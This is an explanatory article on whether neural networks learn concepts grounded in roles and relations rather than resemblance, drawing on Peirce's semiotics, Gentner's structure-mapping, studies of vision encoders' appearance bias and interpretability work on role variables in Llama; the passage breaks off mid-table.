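# Whether AI systems can learn grounded concepts that do not rest on resemblance, and whether people can understand them

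## What is a concept that does not rest on resemblance?

A concept is whatever lets a person, an animal or a machine treat different things as the same for some purpose. Many concepts group things that look alike, so someone who has seen a few apples will recognise the next one. Other concepts join things that look nothing alike. People connect apples with Eve, Snow White, Isaac Newton and presents for schoolteachers, and nobody could discover these connections just by looking at an apple. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far their systems learn connections of this sort, whether what the systems learn is tied to the world, and whether people can understand it well enough to supervise the systems.

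Suppose an apple lies on a table with a bite taken out of it. It looks rather like a tomato. The bite mark shows that someone ate from it, because teeth made the mark. The word "apple" names it only because English speakers use the word that way; French speakers say "pomme". People also associate apples with Eve, who ate the forbidden fruit, with Snow White, who ate a poisoned apple, and with Newton, who told friends that a falling apple had set him thinking about gravity. The association with Eve also owes much to custom, since Genesis doesn't name the fruit and European writers and painters later made it an apple.

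### Icon, index and symbol

The usual terms for these links come from the American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce. In *What Is a Sign?* (1894), he sorted signs by what connects them to the things they stand for. An *icon* stands for its object by resemblance, as a drawing of an apple does. An *index* stands for its object through a real connection, usually a physical one. A weathercock shows the direction of the wind because the wind turns it, and the bite mark shows an eater because the eater made it. A *symbol* stands for its object by convention or habit, as the word "apple" does.

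According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, Peirce also held that a sign signifies only when it produces an understanding in someone, which he called the interpretant. By 1903 he suspected that pure icons and pure indices hardly exist. For example, a painted apple in Eve's hand resembles a fruit, its brushstrokes show how the painter worked, and a viewer who knows the story sees it as a symbol of the Fall. Photographs are also mixed. Peirce remarked that a photograph looks exactly like its object in some respects, but only because light physically forced it to, which makes it an index in that respect.

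A symbol such as the word "apple" refers to a kind of thing and does not by itself pick out the apple on the table. Peirce imagined two men on a country road, one of whom remarks that the owner of "that house" is the richest man in the area. The other learns nothing until he can see which house is meant. To refer to a particular thing, words need some index, such as a pointing finger or a known landmark.

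The anthropologist Terrence Deacon (1997) turned Peirce's classification into a hierarchy in *Symbols Aren't Simple*, a chapter of his book *The Symbolic Species*. He argued that an interpreter builds indices out of icons and symbols out of indices. This has some basis in Peirce (1902), who wrote in *Three trichotomies of Signs* that an index involves "a sort of Icon" and a symbol "a sort of Index".

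The lowest level of Deacon's hierarchy is the icon, which he takes to be a failure to tell things apart. A bird scanning a tree passes over a camouflaged moth because it doesn't distinguish the moth's wing from bark. An index needs three recognitions of likeness. Someone who smells smoke recognises the smell from earlier occasions, recalls fires that were like one another, and recognises that smell and fire went together in the same way each time. This recurring pairing brings fire to mind when no fire is in view.

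Deacon argues that a word keeps its reference through its relations to other words, rather than through a learned pairing of a sound with a thing. First, a rat that hears "food" and gets none soon stops responding, yet "skunk" keeps its meaning for people who almost never meet a skunk, and "unicorn" keeps its meaning for everybody. Second, the rat's associations are independent, so one can change without affecting the rest, whereas words depend on one another, as they do in a thesaurus.

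His main evidence comes from chimpanzees. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and Duane Rumbaugh taught several of them to use a keyboard of lexigrams, abstract shapes that stood for foods and actions. Two chimps, Sherman and Austin, had to combine one of two "verb" shapes with one of four foods or drinks. After training on single pairs, some of the chimps kept repeating the latest pair, and others strung together everything they had learned. The experimenters then ran thousands of trials in which wrong combinations earned no reward, until the errors stopped. When they introduced new foods with new lexigrams, Sherman and Austin used these correctly at once or after a few mistakes, whereas earlier lexigrams had taken hundreds of trials.

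A later test included Lana, a chimp who had learned many more lexigrams, but one pair at a time. Lana learned to sort foods and tools into separate pans faster than Sherman and Austin, and all three sorted new items correctly. All three also learned to label familiar items with a lexigram for "food" or "tool", but only Sherman and Austin could label new items.

Three animals with different training histories are not enough evidence for a theory of language, and Deacon himself calls his attempts to get inside the chimps' heads "fantasy". The test is still a good one, because a learner that has stored the system can fit a new item into it right away, while one that has stored only pairs must learn each new pair from scratch. This difference shows up in behaviour, so we can look for it in a machine as easily as in a chimp.

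### Two kinds of likeness

Peirce's scheme concerns how a sign stands for something. Psychologists have asked a related question, which is what makes two things alike. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) distinguishes attributes from relations by how many slots they have. An attribute has one, as in RED(apple), while a relation has two or more, as in EATS(Eve, apple) or GIVES(pupil, apple, teacher). *Attribute similarity* is likeness in items' own properties, such as colour, shape or kind, whereas *relational similarity* is likeness in how items or their parts relate to one another, whatever they look like.

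Gentner's standard example compares a hydrogen atom to the solar system. The electron revolves around the nucleus as a planet revolves around the sun, but people don't infer from this that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. A sunflower looks like the sun but shares none of its relations, so she calls the pair a mere appearance match. Another star system would share both attributes and relations with ours.

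When people draw an analogy, they prefer to carry over relations that are connected to one another, a preference Gentner calls *systematicity*. "The sun is more massive than a planet" and "the sun is hotter than a planet" have the same form, but only the comparison of mass transfers to the atom, because mass helps to explain why one body circles the other. Systematicity also explains why Eve's apple matches Pandora's box so well, whatever the colour of the fruit. In both stories, a prohibition leads to curiosity, then disobedience, then lasting misery for everyone.

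Gentner concedes that, logically, any relation can be reworded as an attribute: instead of saying that God forbade Eve the apple, one can give the apple the single property "forbidden-to-Eve". But she intends the distinction to describe how people represent a situation, not what a logician could do with it. This seems right, but it means that facts about apples cannot settle whether a network has stored a relation or an opaque label that happens to give the same answers. Someone has to look inside the network, or test it on cases where the two would give different answers.

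People are a modest standard for AI systems to meet, because they often rely on resemblance. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue a point by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the new scenario resembled it on the surface, but 30% did when only the underlying relations matched.

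### Same kind, same scene, same role

A *taxonomic* link joins things of the same kind, such as apples and pears. A *thematic* link joins things that occur together in one event or practice, such as cows and milk. A *role* is a place in a relation or story that different things can fill. Gentner and Kurtz (2004), in *Relational Categories*, write robbery as robbery(thief, goods, victim), a structure with three roles. Some categories consist of whatever fills a role. A gift is anything a giver hands over to a recipient, and a guard is anyone or anything that protects.

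Thematic groups and role categories are easy to confuse because neither depends on what things look like. Gentner and Kurtz use a trip to the cinema to show the difference. The ticket, the popcorn and the date form a thematic group because they are all part of the same outing, though each plays a different role in it. A role category would instead include tickets for films, concerts and buses, which play the same role in different outings.

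| Partner for the apple | Kind of link | What joins them |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Attribute similarity | Both are red, round and smooth |
| Pear | Taxonomic | Both are fruits of the same botanical family |
| Eve | Thematic | Both occur in one story |
| Pandora's box | Role | Each is the forbidden thing |

Concepts of this kind are common. Gentner and Kurtz report that about half of the 100 most frequent nouns in a large collection of British English were rated as relational, though the ratings were informal. People find it harder to list examples of relational categories. Given four minutes per category, they listed about 14 examples for categories such as barrier or trap, compared with about 23 for categories such as fruit or animal.

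People also tend to prefer thematic links to shared roles when both are available. Goldwater and Markman (2011), in *Categorizing entities by common role*, asked 30 participants which of two items made the better category with a target. For "lock", the options were "key", which goes with a lock, and "security guard", which does the same job. Participants chose the thematic partner on 80% of trials. When the experimenters told a new group that the lock "is a goppin" and asked them to pick the other goppin, participants chose the role partner 66% of the time, compared with 38% when "goppin" was an adjective. In a further experiment, participants who first rated the items' similarity chose the role partner 41% of the time, compared with 21% for those who first rated how easy the items were to picture.

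So the participants could already see the role, and a name or a comparison led them to use it. Similarly, a model that matches the lock with the key may still have the concept of a guard. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a model has the concept of a forbidden thing because it connects "apple" with "Eve". It may connect them only because the two words often appear together.

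### What a network stores

An artificial neural network turns each input into a *vector*, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. This list is the network's *representation* of the input. Treated as coordinates, the numbers define an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

Researchers commonly compare two such arrows by the angle between them. *Cosine similarity* multiplies the matching coordinates, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

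cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Take a toy network with two coordinates, one for being red and round and one for being a forbidden thing in a story. Let the tomato be (5, 0), Pandora's box (0, 5) and the apple (4, 3). The apple then scores 20/25 = 0.8 with the tomato and 15/25 = 0.6 with the box. If the apple is (3, 4) instead, the scores swap. The fruit has not changed, only the weight that the network gives to its story. (Real coordinates rarely have such tidy meanings.)

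Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are, not how much two things resemble each other. The vectors for "apple" and "orchard" may be close because the words appear together in so many sentences. The score does not show why two vectors are close. It is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show that Eve ate the apple rather than the reverse. To represent that difference, a network needs something like a *role variable*, an internal state that encodes which role an item fills rather than which item it is.

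The numbers come from training. A *training objective* is a formula that scores the network's output. The training program feeds in an example, computes the score, and calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal weights would affect it. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats the process many times. One common objective gives a better score when the network labels a photograph correctly. Another does so when the network correctly guesses the next word of a text, and a third when a picture's vector is close to the vector of its caption.

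None of these formulas mentions forbidden fruit, but training favours any distinction that improves the score. Separating forbidden fruit from other fruit does little to help a network that is rewarded only for the label "apple". It is much more useful for predicting the next word in myths, sermons and fairy tales. The objective alone does not determine whether the network learns forbidden fruit as a role or as a large collection of word associations.

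### "Indexical" and "symbolic"

"Index" and "indexical" mean different things to different specialists. For Peirce, an index has a real connection to its object. In the philosophy of language, an indexical is a word such as "I" or "here", whose reference shifts with the speaker and the place. These senses overlap, since Peirce counted demonstrative pronouns as indices (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In research on neural networks, an index is often a pointer, an internal state that marks where information is stored without containing it. *A Metasemantic-Metapragmatic Framework for Taxonomizing Multimodal Communicative Alignment* (Ji, 2025) extends "indexical" further, to cover social and cultural association, as when a city hall represents its city. In that usage, the apple on a teacher's desk is indexical, but Peirce would call it a symbol because its meaning depends on custom. It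 seems best to keep "index" for real connections and to use plainer names for the rest.

"Symbolic" is even more confusing, because Peirce used it to mean conventional, while in AI it describes systems that apply explicit rules to expressions with variables. For example, such a system infers HAS(z, y) from GIVES(x, y, z), whatever x, y and z are. Peirce used letters in the same way when he wrote that if A and B are married, C is their child and D is A's brother, then D is C's uncle. But he classed those letters as indices, because each one only points at somebody, so the variables in symbolic AI are not symbols in his sense. In 1894 he already thought the word had too many meanings, and he claimed only to be returning it to its old Greek sense of a convention or contract. Ji uses "rule-like" instead to avoid the confusion.

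The difference is more than a matter of wording. A network could use the word "apple" exactly as English speakers do, and so use a symbol in Peirce's sense, without having any variables inside it. A program for family trees could manipulate its variables correctly even if nothing connected them to any real family.

If an AI system appears to link the apple with Eve, we can ask three questions about it. The first is whether it has learned the structure, so that it predicts the expected consequences when a new object takes the forbidden role. The second is whether the structure is *grounded*, meaning that something connects the representation to the things it is about, and whether that connection comes from perception, action or the usage of people who have handled apples. The third is whether the concept is *legible*, meaning that a person can state it well enough to predict what the system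 will do in new cases. A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a lookup table of famous apples is legible but contains no roles, and a network might have a precise role variable that nobody has managed to put into words.

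## Why do image models group things by how they look?

A *vision encoder* is a network that turns an image into a vector, with no language model attached. Image search engines compare these vectors to find similar pictures, and many larger AI systems use a vision encoder as their first stage. An encoder will only connect an apple with Pandora's box if its training rewards giving the two similar vectors. Most encoders learn from one of three rewards, and two of these do hardly anything to connect things that look different.

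### Three ways to train an encoder

The traditional method uses class labels. ImageNet, the best-known collection, sorts more than a million photographs into 1,000 classes. The network turns each photograph into a vector z, then scores each class k by multiplying z with a list of weights for that class, w_k. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(w_k · z) / Σ_j exp(w_j · z)

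Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the right class. To do well, the network has to put photographs of apples where a flat boundary can separate them from everything else, but it gains nothing by putting them near pears. Lee, Lee and Kim point out in *Do Vision Models Encode Object-Level Semantic Relatedness?* that a network can predict categories well whether or not it places dogs closer to wolves than to school buses.

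Labels don't specify which classes should be grouped together, so appearance probably determines much of the grouping. Pictures that share colours, textures and backgrounds produce similar signals in a network's early layers. Training separates them if their labels differ, but it doesn't reward the network for bringing together two classes that look different. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) compared six pretrained networks with versions trained further on ImageNet labels. The further training made the networks' categories more compact, but it did not reliably bring them closer to people's judgments of which objects are alike. Agreement rose by 10 percentage points in one network, fell by 7 in another, and changed by less than one point on average.

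Self-supervised models learn without labels. In DINO, a widely used version, the training program cuts several crops out of one photograph and alters their colours. It then trains one copy of the network to give the same output for its crop as a second copy gives for a different crop. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first's, and some further adjustments stop both copies from giving the same output for every picture. The network learns to ignore framing and lighting, and to recognise which parts and surroundings belong to one scene. If dogs and leashes often appear in the same photograph, the network may learn some of that link. But the training never involves comparing the meanings of two different photographs, and nothing in a photograph of an apple on a table connects the apple to Eve.

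Captions can teach image models some connections that don't depend on looks. OpenAI's CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on millions of captioned pictures. Training moves each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. Two pictures that look nothing alike will therefore end up closer if people write similar things about them. For example, a painting of Eve and a photograph of a cider press might both have "apple" in their captions. Researchers have also found units in CLIP that respond to a single character or theme in photographs, drawings and written names. However, most captions just name what the picture shows.

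Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that how well networks matched human judgments of similarity depended on their training data and objective, and essentially not at all on their scale or architecture. Networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. We would expect this if networks group objects mainly by appearance, since a crown and a throne look nothing alike and belong together only because of what monarchs do with them.

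### How people and networks sort the same objects

A single score for agreement between people and a network does not show which properties they disagree about. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares these properties by giving both the same test. In the *odd-one-out task*, a participant sees three pictures, say an apple, a pear and a tennis ball, and picks the one that fits least well. The remaining two count as the more similar pair. Because the third picture keeps changing, many such choices together show how similar two objects are across different contexts, without anyone having to define similarity in advance.

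Mahner and colleagues used 4.7 million existing choices that people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects. They compared these with choices simulated from VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They fed the network 13 photographs of each object, 24,102 in all, and recorded the 4,096 numbers in the layer just before the class scores as a vector for each photograph. To simulate a choice among three photographs, they took the dot product of each pair of vectors and counted the pair with the largest product as the most similar. They simulated 20 million choices this way.

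They then looked for the shortest list of properties that would predict each set of choices. The procedure gave every object a score on each of 150 dimensions. Most scores had to be close to zero, because a real object has only a few notable properties, and no score could be negative, so that one property could not cancel out another. These constraints tend to produce dimensions that a person can name, such as "round" or "food-related". The procedure then discarded the dimensions on which almost every object scored close to zero, leaving 68 for people and 70 for the network. These accounted for about 83% and 84% of the variation in similarity, respectively.

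The two lists were about equally long. Two raters looked at the highest-scoring pictures for each dimension and classified it as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, with a few mixed ones, whereas the network had a far larger share of visual and mixed dimensions, such as "green" or "stringy". The raters came from the researchers' own laboratory but did not know which dimensions came from people. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. A separate test of how well each dimension could be predicted from a text model's vectors for the objects' names gave a similar pattern.

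Even where a human dimension and a network dimension seemed to match, they often covered different objects. Animals consistently scored high on the human animal dimension. On the network's nearest equivalent, some animals scored very low, while cages and mesh scored high, perhaps because photographs of animals often include them. The researchers found this mismatch only when they compared the human and network dimensions side by side. When they examined the network's dimensions alone, they mapped which parts of a picture raised a score, generated new pictures that maximised it, and edited the colour, shape and background of existing ones. The results of these tests largely confirmed the dimensions' labels.

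Overall, human and network similarities correlated at 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers also removed one dimension at a time and measured how much each choice changed. Semantic dimensions mattered most to people's choices, while visual or mixed dimensions mattered most to the network's. Even so, in a sizable share of cases the two picked the same odd one out based on different dimensions. An apple and a pear, for example, can be grouped together because both are fruit or because both are round.

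VGG-16 dates from 2014, so on its own it is a poor guide to current systems. In the supplement to their 2024 preprint, Mahner and colleagues repeated the ratings for four later networks, none newer than 2021: two classifiers (ResNet50 and DenseNet), a self-supervised network (Barlow Twins) and CLIP. All four showed the visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP. This fits the idea that captions help, but CLIP was also trained on much more varied pictures, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

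"Semantic" also covers more than one kind of link here, including what kind of thing an object is, such as food or technology, and what people know about it, such as its softness. A "fire-related" dimension is closer to a thematic link, since a candle and a fire engine are neither alike nor the same kind of thing. But photographs of single objects give participants little reason to think of stories or roles. The study shows that people use information beyond appearance more than these networks do, mostly information about what kind of thing an object is.

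### Retraining on human judgments

Human judgments can also serve as training data. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used them to reorganise several encoders, including label-trained classifiers, two generations of DINO, and SigLIP, a successor to CLIP. The human choices covered only 1,854 pictures, one for each object, which is very little data for retraining a large network.

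They therefore built a "teacher" that could imitate human choices on new pictures. They took a large SigLIP encoder and learned one transformation of its vectors, x′ = Wx + b, which stretches, rotates and shifts the whole space so that the similarities fit the human data. This raised the encoder's agreement with people from 44% to 62%, close to the 67% or so at which people agree with one another on this task.

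Next, they used the teacher's vectors to sort ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters and drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability that each pair is the most similar:

P(a, b) = exp(S_ab / τ) / [exp(S_ij / τ) + exp(S_ik / τ) + exp(S_jk / τ)]

Here S is the product of two pictures' vectors, i, j and k are the three pictures, a and b are any two of them, and τ controls how strongly the probabilities favor one pair. The encoders then learned to reproduce all three probabilities, so they could learn that pairing apple with pear is a clear choice while pairing apple with tomato is a close one. A penalty kept their weights near the original values to preserve what they had already learned.

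To test the result, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, at three levels of difficulty. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Pictures in the triplet | Encoders before | Encoders after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

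The "before" column supports the account of class labels given above. Classifiers did about as well as people at spotting which two pictures belonged to the same category. When all three categories differed, the standard classifier scored 36%, hardly better than guessing. It had learned where the boundaries between classes lie and almost nothing that people would recognise about how the classes relate. For example, it placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, and retraining moved them towards other animals. (The retrained encoders could score above the level of human agreement because the correct answer was the majority's choice, from which individual people often depart.)

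The reorganisation had practical benefits too. When the encoders classified pictures after seeing one example of each class, retraining improved the result in 32 of 40 combinations of encoder and test. It also helped when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and on photographs that models tend to get wrong. These benefits may not extend to human-like learning, however. The earlier *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared networks with people learning from a few pictures, and none of the older alignment methods it covered consistently made the networks more like people.

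These gains were measured on categories. The new test drew its triplets from WordNet, a database that files dogs under animals and animals under living things, and the researchers used the same hierarchy to track how the vectors moved. The original human choices may include some thematic ones, since somebody who sees a dog, a wolf and a leash might pair the dog with the leash. But better scores on WordNet categories do not show that the retrained encoders handle such pairs any better. Muttenthaler and colleagues list as a limitation that their models do not account for context or higher-order relations. Grouping the apple depends on context, because it goes with a pear in a discussion of fruit and with Eve in a discussion of Genesis, and an encoder of this sort gives the same picture the same vector in both.

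### Links across kinds

Lee and colleagues tested whether 20 image encoders capture thematic links, without training them further. Each trial has a query picture, a related picture and an unrelated one that resembles the query in colour or shape. The encoder passes if the related picture's vector is closer to the query's than the unrelated picture's is. The test used 400 triplets from an existing psychological test and 1,000 new ones. The encoders recognised links such as dog and wolf more reliably than links such as dog and leash, and unrelated pictures misled them more when they resembled the query in shape rather than colour. Encoders that had learned from language beat picture-only encoders with similar ImageNet accuracy by up to 22.5 percentage points on the psychological test.

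Without human scores on the same trials, it is hard to say how bad the encoders' weakness is. The thematic pairs were also fairly easy. A corkscrew and a wine bottle often appear in the same photograph, so an encoder might learn that link from pictures alone, but it could hardly learn the link between Newton and gravity that way.

Analogies are a harder test because the encoder has to represent how two things differ. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) took analogies from research on text, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". They collected about five to ten pictures of each of 746 concepts and averaged the vectors for each concept. For this example, they calculated woman − man + king and checked whether queen was among the ten nearest concepts. Every text model they tried succeeded more than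 75% of the time, and every image encoder less than 45%. CLIP's image encoders did best of the image encoders and its text encoders did worst of the text models, possibly because training on pairs of images and text made the two kinds of encoder more alike.

Random guessing would succeed only about 1% of the time, so the image encoders had learned some of this structure. Their failures are also partly due to the pictures. Many of the analogies concern capitals and countries, and a photograph of the Eiffel Tower doesn't show that Paris is the capital of France. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that such concepts are hard to capture in images. This difficulty helps explain why pictures alone teach such links poorly, more than it counts as a flaw in the test.

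They also give examples from DINOv3, a 2025 self-supervised encoder, that suggest newer encoders still group images by appearance. Two photographs of a small bird on a branch had almost identical captions, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, but their similarity in the encoder was −0.06. Two city scenes had a similarity of 0.96 in the encoder, although the similarity of their captions was only 0.44. These are extreme cases, since the two scores differed by more than 0.4 in only about 2% of the pairs they examined.

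### Captions with the objects removed

If the reward determines what an encoder groups together, a reward for shared relations should produce relational groupings. *Relational Visual Similarity* (Nguyen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tried this. One of its examples pairs a row of matches at successive stages of burning with a row of bananas at successive stages of ripening. The rows differ in colour and in kind of object, but one description fits both: "transformation of {subject} over time". The paper calls this an anonymous caption because it has a blank in place of the object.

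The researchers first trained a model to pick out pictures with some reusable pattern or logic, which kept about 7 in 1,000 pictures from a large web collection. Anonymous captions for these were hard to write, because a single picture does not show which details matter. So people assembled 532 groups of two to ten pictures, with a shared pattern in each group. A *vision-language model*, a language model that also takes images as input, wrote one caption for each group, and people checked the captions. They used these groups to train a captioning model, which then captioned 114,881 pictures one by one.

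The final step resembles the training of CLIP. For a batch of B pictures with vectors v and captions with vectors t, the training minimises a *contrastive loss*:

L = −(1/B) Σ_i log [ exp(v_i · t_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(v_i · t_j / τ) ]

The fraction is large when picture i lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Since the captions no longer mention matches or bananas, the network can improve its score only by finding what the captions do mention. The picture vectors come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters, and the result is called relsim.

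In the test, each method searched a database of about 28,000 pictures for the one most similar to each of 1,000 query pictures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated each retrieved picture from 0 to 10 for the logic it shared with the query, and was told to ignore visual likeness and shared subject matter. The average ratings were 4.56 for LPIPS (a measure of low-level visual similarity), 5.14 for DINO, 5.91 for CLIP and 6.77 for relsim. One would expect this order from the three kinds of training, with captions ahead of self-supervision.

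Relsim beat CLIP only modestly, by less than one point out of ten, and a measure that compares only low-level appearance came within about two points of the best score. GPT-4o assigned these scores, and it may itself misjudge some relations. A study with human participants partly addresses this concern. Participants compared relsim's choice with another method's and preferred relsim's in 42.5% to 60.7% of cases, depending on the other method, with ties allowed.

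A more serious problem is that the training and test pictures came from one pipeline. The same filter selected both, and the researchers split them at random, so the test mostly covers patterns like those in training. Some of these patterns are not relations in Gentner's sense. One caption describes a monochrome picture with one brightly coloured object, which is a fact about how the picture looks. A little evidence comes from outside the pipeline, where the researchers collected by hand 200 pairs of pictures that shared an idea. These pairs averaged 0.88 on relsim but only 0.66 on CLIP. A stricter test would leave whole types of relation out of the training and check whether the model still recognised them.

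Nguyen and colleagues also trained CLIP and DINO on the same anonymous captions with the same loss. Both improved but still performed worse than relsim. The researchers conclude that recognizing relational likeness requires knowledge of the world, which the language model has and a pure vision encoder lacks. This is plausible, since someone who did not know that matches burn down would see only a row of sticks of different lengths.

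However, the comparison changes several things at once. The usual CLIP and DINO encoders have well under a billion parameters, so relsim also had the advantage of size. The captions came from a version of the same Qwen model that relsim is built on, which may have made them easier for relsim to match than for the other two. A fairer comparison would use a vision encoder of similar size, or a vision-language model whose language part had never learned from text. It would also use captions written by people or by an unrelated model.

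The Qwen model already had knowledge of matches and bananas, but it needed training on groups of pictures that shared a pattern before it used that knowledge. When the researchers had the original model write an anonymous caption from a single picture and searched with the captions, the retrieved pictures scored only 4.86, below both plain CLIP and DINO, because the captions kept mentioning the objects. Similarly, Goldwater and Markman's participants chose the shared role more often after they had compared the items.

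## How can a network represent a role rather than a thing?

A network needs a role variable to record who ate what, and not just that Eve and the apple go together. Researchers have argued for decades about whether networks can learn one from examples alone. The best evidence that they can comes from a puzzle simple enough for us to follow the network's solution from start to finish.

A language model reads "cat dog cat", then "tree lamp tree", then "spoon river", and has to supply the next word. The rule is ABA, so the answer is "spoon". If the examples were "cat dog dog" and "tree lamp lamp", the rule would be ABB and the answer "river". The experimenters pick the words at random, so neither word associations nor resemblance can help. "Spoon" shares only its place in the pattern with "cat" and "tree". Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind to study seven-month-old infants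 in 1999, and the puzzle has been a standard test for symbols in human thought ever since.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave 2,000 such puzzles to Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters. It got 95% of them right, and the researchers then looked inside the model to find out how.

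### From words to roles and back

Llama is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. *Attention heads* are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. From each token's vector, a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v. Its output for token i is a weighted average of the values of that token and the ones before it:

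output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The match between query and key determines where the information comes from, and the value determines what information arrives. The match and the value can concern different things, which makes the solution possible.

The process starts in the early layers, with attention heads that Yang and colleagues call *symbol abstraction heads*. In "cat dog cat", the query of the last word matches the key of the first because both words are "cat". The heads then mostly fetch the matched word's position in the example, "first", whereas a simple copying head would fetch "cat". The vector for the last word then records that this word repeats the first one. In "cat dog dog", the last word matches the second, so the heads fetch "second". The result is a role variable,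 since "tree lamp tree" produces much the same output as "cat dog cat" even though they share no words.

The next step takes place in the middle layers, at the end of the prompt, just after "spoon river". *Symbolic induction heads* there give most weight to the last word of each finished example. They copy that word's role forward as a prediction that the next item will also fill role A. At this point the network has predicted a role but not a word. In the later layers, *retrieval heads* match the predicted role to the item that fills it in the unfinished example, and retrieve the word "spoon". Programmers call this last step dereferencing, which means using an address to look up what is stored there.

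### Changing the role but not the word

This account was a hypothesis, and Yang and colleagues tested it with a *causal intervention*: they changed an internal state and checked whether the output changed as predicted. They ran the model on pairs of prompts whose examples looked like "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Both examples end in "cat", but "cat" fills role A in one and role B in the other. They copied a head's output from the second run into the first and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other answer:

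s = [f(y′) − f(y)]_after − [f(y′) − f(y)]_before

Here f(y) is the model's score for the original answer, and f(y′) is its score for the answer that the other role requires. The copied output belongs to the same word in both runs, so the word's identity cannot explain a shift. In a second test, they kept the rule and swapped the two words of the unfinished example, which identified the heads that carry words.

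Only a small share of the model's heads had a strong effect, and they appeared at the expected words and in the expected order of layers. As Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers had the same effect only once almost all of them were removed.

The variables are not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two types of head grouped mainly by role but also, to some extent, by word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this remaining information about the word might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. The study covers a single model, and the copying experiments used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

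### Relation vectors and function vectors

Researchers had already found simpler relations inside networks. In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues showed that adding the difference between the word vectors for "woman" and "man" to the vector for "king" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". This difference is a *relation vector* that also applies to other pairs. But it relates the fixed vectors of familiar words, so it cannot give "spoon" one role in one puzzle and a different role in the next.

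A *function vector* comes closer, because the network builds it while reading the prompt. If a prompt lists several words, each followed by its opposite, certain attention heads produce a vector that represents the task. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers can extract this vector and insert it into a new prompt that has no examples, which makes the model produce opposites there too. Yang and colleagues found that the heads responsible are largely the same as their symbolic induction heads. Across all the heads in the model, the function-vector and symbolic-induction scores correlated at 0.82. The correlation with ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeat what followed it, was only 0.13.

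Opiełka and Rosenbusch (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors extracted for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. This suggests that a function vector does not stand for a concept such as "opposite" in general, since it should then be the same however one poses the question. The researchers then built *concept vectors* from heads chosen by a different criterion, whether a head's output for the same concept stayed similar across formats. These vectors were more stable and steered the model better than function vectors when the format changed, but function vectors did better when it stayed the same.

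So a state can cause the right answer without holding the concept in a general form. Concept vectors also have limits. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) examined 600 prompts in a later 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the vectors were stable for "antonym" and "category" but not for "previous" or "next". Finding a reusable vector for one relation is therefore weak evidence that the network has one for another.

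### When does training produce a role variable?

Llama's training data are too large and varied for researchers to tell which part led to its role variables. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, therefore trained networks from scratch on only these puzzles. Most had the 12-layer transformer design of GPT-2 Small but only about 90 million parameters, because their vocabularies were small. Each puzzle had a finished example followed by an unfinished one, as in "cat dog cat spoon river", but with meaningless labels instead of words.

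Their main tool was a role swap. Let z be the running vector of the third token, the one that shows whether the rule is ABA or ABB. They averaged z over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a role vector ê_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens to get ê_B. The tokens cancel out, so the two averages differ only in what the rule contributes. Then, for a new ABA prompt, they made this change at every layer:

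z ← z − ê_A + ê_B

For an ABB prompt they did the reverse. The words in the prompt stay the same. If the network relies on a role variable, it should now answer "river" instead of "spoon". The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the network gives exactly the answer the opposite rule requires.

| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
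| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
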